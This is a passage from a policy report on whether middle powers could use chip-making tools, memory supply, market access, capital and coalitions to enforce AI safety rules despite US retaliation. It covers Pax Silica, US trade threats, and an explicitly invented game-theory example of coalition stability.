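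If the Commission drops its inquiries this winter, outsiders will find it hard to tell why. Leicht would have some reason to attribute the decision to American pressure, but the research exemption also gives officials a defensible legal reason to stop. The EU could remove that ambiguity by amending the Act to cover dangerous tests inside companies, though it would have to pass this stricter law under American scrutiny.

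## Whether middle powers have leverage and can hold together

If the United States punishes a government for enforcing an AI safety rule, that government's ability to hold out depends partly on what it could withhold in return. Middle powers produce some of the equipment used to make every advanced chip, and they have customers, electricity, researchers and money that AI companies want. But these assets are spread across countries with different interests, and a country that withholds one usually harms itself too.

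### The gap in money and computing

Middle powers cannot match American spending on AI. Brookings cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the reported Chinese figure, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) are likely to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure.

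The EU's main response is a tender, opened on 30 July 2026, for up to seven very large AI computing centres, which it calls "gigafactories". The EU and its members will provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. If they raise all of it, the total will be about $35 billion, or what the five American companies spend in roughly eighteen days.

The gap in output is smaller than the gap in funding. South Korea's science ministry counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Brookings considers the Korean result striking for a country with so much less money, though the Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

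Spending is also a poor measure of bargaining power, because a company with $100 billion to spend on data centres cannot open them without memory chips.

### What middle powers could withhold

The table lists the main assets. The times are rough estimates of how long a developer could carry on before it noticed the loss.

| Asset | Who controls it | Time before it hurts | Cost of using it | Possible American response |
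|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | The Netherlands, through export licences for ASML; Germany and Japan for optics and other tools | A year or more | Lost sales; customers fund rival suppliers | Cut off American parts; widen export rules |
| Memory chips and materials | South Korea for memory; Japan for chemicals and wafers | Weeks to months | Lost sales in a growing business | Tariffs; support for American suppliers; pressure through defence ties |
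| Markets | The EU and national governments, through sales rules and purchasing | Weeks to months | Users lose the best models | Tariffs; fees on foreign services; chip licences |
| Data-centre sites | Gulf states, Nordic countries, Canada | Years for new sites; days for existing ones | Lost investment and tax revenue | Refuse to license chips; build elsewhere |
| Researchers | Mostly the researchers themselves | Years | Higher pay, or limits on people's freedom | Visas and better offers |
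| Capital | Gulf, Norwegian and Canadian investment funds | Months, at the next funding round | Lower returns | Find other investors |

ASML's machines are the best-known source of leverage, but a slow and indirect one. ASML sells them to chipmakers, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. If the Netherlands banned exports, those chipmakers would keep the machines they already have, so the ban would delay new factories without stopping the supply of Nvidia chips. If ASML also stopped servicing its machines, production would suffer sooner, but the harm would fall first on Taiwan. The United States could retaliate effectively, because ASML builds the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego and American export rules already cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

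The Dutch government would also need support from its neighbours, because the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a coherent semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power.

South Korea could act much faster. Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed beside the processor. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. An export ban would hurt chipmakers as soon as their stocks of this memory ran out. The American company Micron also makes it, but could not quickly replace both Korean suppliers. But South Korea relies on American troops to deter North Korea, and its government would be risking that protection to enforce a rule on software.

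Withholding a product also gives its buyers a reason to develop other sources. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers, according to Liu. American companies have far more money to do the same, so a country might be able to use such leverage only once.

Middle powers have less leverage over China than over the United States. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, largely because Washington objected, so it cannot now threaten to stop those sales. Liu notes that China depends heavily on Germany and South Korea for purified silicon, and the two countries could restrict it. Market access is a weaker tool against Chinese developers because many of them publish open-weight models. A coalition that used the same measures against both leading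 powers would therefore put much more pressure on the United States.

Market access is the easiest asset to use in a measured way, because a government can restrict one model, wait for the developer's response and lift the restriction when the developer complies. According to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), the United States exported more than $191 billion of digitally deliverable services to the EU in 2022, $104 billion more than it imported. ITIF is an American think tank partly funded by technology companies. Most of that trade is unrelated to frontier models, but several of the companies involved build them. The dependence is mutual, because Europe relies on American technology for about 90 percent of its cloud infrastructure.

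Sites and capital give a country the most leverage before a deal is signed. Chatham House advises countries to bargain with them then, as the United Arab Emirates did over Stargate. The Emirates also signed the Call for Control, so it could reasonably make independent testing a condition of its next investment in a developer.

Selling existing shares would achieve less. If Norway's sovereign wealth fund sold its shares in Microsoft, another investor would own them and Microsoft would have just as much money. Researchers give governments the least leverage, because a democracy cannot order them to stay and American companies can usually pay more.

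### An invented example of why coalitions fail

A country may want a safety rule but prefer that other countries enforce it. The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in each of ten states. Complying with a safety rule would cost it $4.5 billion a year and require it to change the model it sells in all ten. If four states make compliance a condition of sale, the developer would lose $4 billion a year by refusing, so it refuses. If five states do, it would lose $5 billion, so it complies.

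The United States retaliates against each state that adopts the rule, which costs that state *r*. All ten states gain *v* if the developer complies, because they all use the safer model. In the table, *r* is $100 million a year and *v* is $300 million.

| States with the rule | Developer complies? | Result for each member | Result for each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No | −*r*, a loss of $100 million | 0 |
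| 5 to 9 | Yes | *v* − *r*, a gain of $200 million | *v*, a gain of $300 million |
| 10 | Yes | *v* − *r*, a gain of $200 million | No outsiders |

With no members, nobody wants to go first. A state that acted alone would lose $100 million and the developer would simply give up its market. Zero members is therefore stable, even though all ten states would be better off if they adopted the rule together. (A state would also lose access to the model, which the example ignores and which would make acting alone even less attractive.)

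A coalition of five is also stable if *v* is greater than *r*. If one member left, the remaining four would be too few to keep the developer complying. The departing state would avoid $100 million of retaliation but lose safety worth $300 million, so all five have reason to stay.

A sixth state has no reason to join, because it already has the safer model and joining would cost it $100 million. If six states belonged, any one could leave, keep the benefit and escape the retaliation.

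A coalition of exactly five is fragile, however. The United States could break it by raising the cost to just one member above $300 million. The other four could prevent this by compensating that member. Each gains $200 million a year from the coalition, so together they could pay up to $800 million. The United States would then have to impose costs of more than $1.1 billion on its target. A promise to share losses would therefore make the coalition much harder to break, if the members believed it.

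Now suppose members also receive something worth *b* that outsiders cannot have, and *b* is greater than *r*. It might be shared computing, access to confidential test results or the right to compete for one another's public contracts. If *b* is $150 million, a state that joins alone gains $50 million, so zero members is no longer a stable outcome. The sixth state and the remaining four each gain the same $50 million by joining. All ten join, and each ends up $350 million better off.

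The extra members also make the coalition harder to break. The United States would have to drive out six states before the developer stopped complying. Each of the first five would leave if retaliation against it exceeded $150 million, because the rule would survive and the state would lose only the members' benefits. The sixth would lose the safer model as well, so it would stay unless retaliation exceeded $450 million.

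These benefits cost money, and many of them, such as a shared market, are worth little until several countries have joined, so the first state to join might still lose by it. The members could solve this by agreeing that the rule takes effect only when five states have ratified it, a condition similar to the coercive plan's 20 percent threshold. But the United States might start punishing governments as soon as they signed.

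Real countries also differ in size. The EU resembles several of the ten states acting together, and its members cannot drop the AI Act one at a time when the US government threatens them. If the EU's market were large enough to make a developer comply, other countries could get the safer model without doing anything themselves. Switzerland is close to this position in relying on the AI Act.

The result would also change if the developer could cheaply make a safer version for members only, which Christoph thinks is possible for much of what AI rules require. Outsiders would then have to adopt the rule to get the safer version. Those that didn't would be left with the riskier one, which could also endanger members if it escaped its developer's control.

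### Pax Silica

The United States already has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and energy for AI. About two dozen countries had joined by June 2026. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent, partly because it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

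Pax Silica offers some benefits only to members. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) describes a planned "Pax Pass" that would speed up members' shipments of AI equipment through Panama. The State Department also plans a $250 million fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. These are small inducements for countries as rich as Japan and Germany, so Pax Silica is weak evidence that reserved benefits attract members. Joining also required very little of members, and governments may have joined more out of fear of missing later decisions about chips.

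That fear seems to have mattered in the EU. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reports that the member states failed to authorise negotiations on 27 March because France would have voted against them. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France saw the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, but denied that it alone had caused the delay. Greece, Finland and Sweden had meanwhile joined individually. The Commission wanted the EU to join as a bloc, arguing that this would create openings for European companies.

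The Commission won France over with final procedural guarantees on how the initiative would be governed and what role the member states would have (Agence Europe, *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*). It signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

In the invented example, all states want the same thing and disagree only about who should pay. France's objection does not fit this very well, because France thought that joining might itself be harmful. A middle-power coalition would face both kinds of disagreement, and paying a reluctant government would not resolve a disagreement about who makes the decisions.

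Members of the American AI alliance were not exempt from American restrictions. When the EU joined on 25 June, the American order against Anthropic still prevented EU citizens from using two of the best American models. In November, the new American licence requirement for AI chips covered Singapore, another member. A middle-power coalition might be able to offer something smaller but more dependable, such as a guaranteed share of a joint computing centre.

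### Pressure to choose

Washington may also make it harder to belong to both groups. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a wider American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the department would tell them that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was an AI organisation that China had launched in July. Kazakhstan, one of its 29 founding members, also belonged to Pax Silica. But the draft did not name China, and its wording could cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

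If it did, governments that joined a middle-power coalition might lose their place in Pax Silica and face tariffs. In the invented example, *r* would rise, and the coalition would need to offer larger benefits to compensate.

The American statement is mild. Its signatories aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment", according to the text reproduced in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. A government could sign that and still require safety tests, but American officials could quote it in any later dispute about those tests.

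In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. EU governments complained of vague definitions and risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Three days later, on 15 November, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation" policy. Neither the EU nor any of its members signed. The meeting was for founders of the initiative, so they may have been absent as much because they weren't invited as because they objected.

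Japan and Britain had signed the Paris Call six days earlier. At least eight of the twenty countries behind the Call for Control also belong to Pax Silica in their own right, including Norway, which started the Call. So far, governments have been able to support AI safety and join the American group at the same time, because none of the texts requires them to refuse an American product.

### How the United States retaliates

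American threats over technology rules and taxes show what a real choice might look like. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office accused the EU of discriminating against American companies and threatened fees or restrictions on European services. It named firms that had benefited from access to the American market, including SAP, DHL and Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. In the statement, which CEPA quotes, the office also warned the governments a coalition would need to recruit next, promising "a similar approach to other countries that pursue an EU-style strategy".

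The pressure then spread. The Korea Times (2026) reports that in April Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had draft trade actions ready and wanted "outcomes" from the EU, Australia and South Korea. In June, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on goods from any EU country planning a new digital services tax (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

The EU nevertheless fined Google €890 million in July for breaking its competition rules for large platforms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Trump announced an investigation the next day under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. DW reports that he turned to this law after the Supreme Court ruled that he had exceeded his authority with earlier, near-global tariffs.

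Section 301 tariffs take longer than a presidential announcement because officials normally have to publish a notice, invite comments and hold hearings first. TrendForce (2026) found that these steps were still pending on 27 July. This would give a coalition some time to prepare. Chip controls leave much less time, as the November rule showed.

Individual countries have given way more readily than the EU as a whole. Canada scrapped its digital tax during trade talks, and France paused a plan to raise its own to 6 percent. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative* reports that Greer cited the French decision while warning that he had tools and would use them if necessary. French domestic politics may also have influenced the decision. The pattern matches what would happen in the invented example if Washington picked out one country at a time, but a few disputes over taxes and competition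 law cannot show how governments would behave over AI safety.

American companies and their supporters would probably also call an AI safety rule discriminatory. ITIF objects to the EU's platform law partly because five of the seven companies it covers are American, and complains that Britain and Japan have adopted similar laws. A rule on frontier models would affect mainly American and Chinese developers, even if governments wrote it fairly. Governments could defend it more easily if France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere had to pass the same tests.

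ITIF prefers a negotiated settlement and treats retaliation as a last resort. Tariffs raise prices for Americans, and restrictions on European companies would hurt their American customers. The United States might therefore threaten more often than it acts, but a threatened government with an election coming may still give way.

### Who would break ranks

The countries with the most useful assets often have the most to lose from a dispute with the United States. South Korea could disrupt chip production fastest, but it depends on American protection. The United Arab Emirates has capital and energy but needs American chips to fill its data centres. Britain has the best testers, but it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration in 2025 and now wants American support at the G20. Canada has no membership in Pax Silica to lose, but it sells most of its exports to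 the United States.

These governments could agree fairly easily on shared tests, since testing alone gives Washington little reason to retaliate. A rule that kept a profitable American model off the market would be much harder to sustain, and members would need to agree in advance how to share the losses. Brookings suggests that its infrastructure programme give countries access in proportion to their contributions and make major decisions by supermajority, so that no single member could block them. A safety coalition could copy both ideas, though most of its members would still need domestic legislation before they could restrict a model.

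The EU already has some protection against economic pressure on individual members. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, adopted in 2023, lets it respond with tariffs or limits on services and public contracts if enough member governments agree. Canada, Japan and South Korea have no such arrangement with the EU or with one another. If the United States singled out one of them for enforcing a common safety rule, the others would have no obligation to help.
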